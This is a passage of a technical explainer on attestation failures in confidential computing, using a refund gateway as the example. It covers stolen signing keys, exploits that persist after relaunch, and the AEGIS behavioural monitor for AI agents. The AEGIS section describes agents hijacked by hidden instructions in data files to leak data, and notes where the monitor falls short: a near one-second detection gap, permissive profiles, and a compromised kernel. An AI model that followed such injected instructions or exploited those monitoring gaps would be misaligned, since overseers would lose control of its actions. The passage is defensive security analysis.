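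Even a proven relaunch may not keep the attacker out. If the image still has the bug, the attacker can send the same malformed request again. If this takes one minute and the retailer relaunches the gateway every hour, the attacker controls it for 59 minutes out of 60.

Stored data can also let the attacker back in. If the gateway saves a queue of unfinished refunds and the malformed request is in it, the new VM will read the request and be compromised through the same bug. The attacker may also have changed each customer's running refund total, so the payment service should rebuild these totals from its own records.

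Encrypting the stored data doesn't solve this problem. A relaunched gateway has to recover its key, so the secure processor gives the same key to the same image on the same server. An attacker who copied that key can still decrypt the data and write false totals. The corrected gateway should therefore encrypt the rebuilt data under a new key that the old image cannot obtain.

### A stolen attestation key

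An attacker who has the key that signs attestation evidence can pass re-attestation without running the gateway. In each epoch, the attacker takes the new epoch ID, adds their own public key and the approved measurement, and signs the result. The verifier finds a recent ID and a valid signature. With one-minute epochs, the attacker would pass 43,200 attestations in 30 days.

Epoch IDs prevent an attacker from reusing old evidence, but an attacker who has the signing key can produce new evidence at any time. A relaunch doesn't help either, since the attacker can put any measurement or report identity in that evidence. The attack ends when the manufacturer revokes the key and the verifier has the new revocation list. If the key is a VCEK or an Intel key, the payment service can also block the affected processor without waiting for the manufacturer.

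Raising the minimum firmware version also works sometimes, because a stolen VCEK cannot sign for a newer version. It fails if the attacker can extract the next key in the same way or has the root seed of a Milan processor. On Intel, the PCK depends on the hardware's firmware level but not on the TDX module version. A recovery that changes only the module, such as number 21, would therefore leave a stolen PCK usable, because the thief could write the new module version into a forged quote.

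Detecting the theft is the hardest part, because forged evidence can look exactly like real evidence. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?*, Elod asks how to give a platform a new key after such a theft and when verifiers would reject the old one. The thread shows no replies.

Two gateways that claim the same processor with different public keys are a possible warning sign. The payment service can check for this if it knows how many gateways the retailer runs. The check will find nothing if the retailer stole the key and runs only the false gateway.

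### Watching what the agent does

Another approach is to check a program's actions as well as its identity. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural attestation. *Attestation is All You Need* presents their system for it, AEGIS, which they designed for shared supercomputers, where an agent with valid credentials may read hidden instructions in a data file and start to leak data.

Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. A monitor on each machine uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, to record when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts programs. The monitor signs a record every second and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its files, suspend it or terminate it.

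AEGIS detected all four test attacks in each of three trials. The median delay was about half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. An attack that began just after a record would go undetected for almost a full second. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, which is little for a data set but enough for a payment credential.

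The tests were also small. In a separate controlled study, switching off any one of four specialized checks let exactly one attack through, which suggests that each check closely matched one of the attacks. One of those checks looks for known patterns of malicious instructions and is off by default, although the paper presents behavioural rules as an alternative to such patterns. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but a system with a 7% false-alarm rate would also raise none in 42 actions about 5% of the time.

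In the refund example, a monitor on the agent's server could detect the agent opening a configuration file that contains a forgotten payment credential, or connecting directly to the payment service. The gateway's hardware evidence would not show either action. A monitor in the gateway's VM could detect the gateway starting a command shell or contacting an unknown address.

It would probably miss the changed limit, because an exploited gateway sends a 20,000-dollar refund to the same address as a 20-dollar one. The payment service is outside the attacker's reach, so it can catch that refund by doing its own check of the amount and the human signature. It should do this even if the gateway's attestation is perfect.

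Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot detect an action that a carelessly written profile allows, and that it depends on a trustworthy kernel and monitor. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore falsify AEGIS's records as easily as an IMA log. Behavioural attestation is a useful addition against hijacked agents and attackers who have not yet reached the kernel, but it cannot replace a relaunch once an attacker controls the kernel.

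The four failures differ in what the next attestation reveals and in what the payment service must do:

| Failure | What new evidence shows | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| An image with a known bug | The old measurement, which passes until the payment service withdraws it | A corrected image, removal of the old reference values, and the end of the current lease |
| Outdated firmware | The old version, which passes until the minimum or Intel's collateral changes | An update, a new minimum and the end of the current lease, with a relaunch if someone may have used the flaw |
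| A program exploited in memory after launch | The correct launch measurement, and log entries only for what the kernel reported | A relaunch from a corrected image, with new keys, clean data and no valid old leases |
| A stolen attestation key | Whatever the thief writes, with a valid signature | Revocation or a block on the processor, or a higher minimum version if the thief has only an older version's key |
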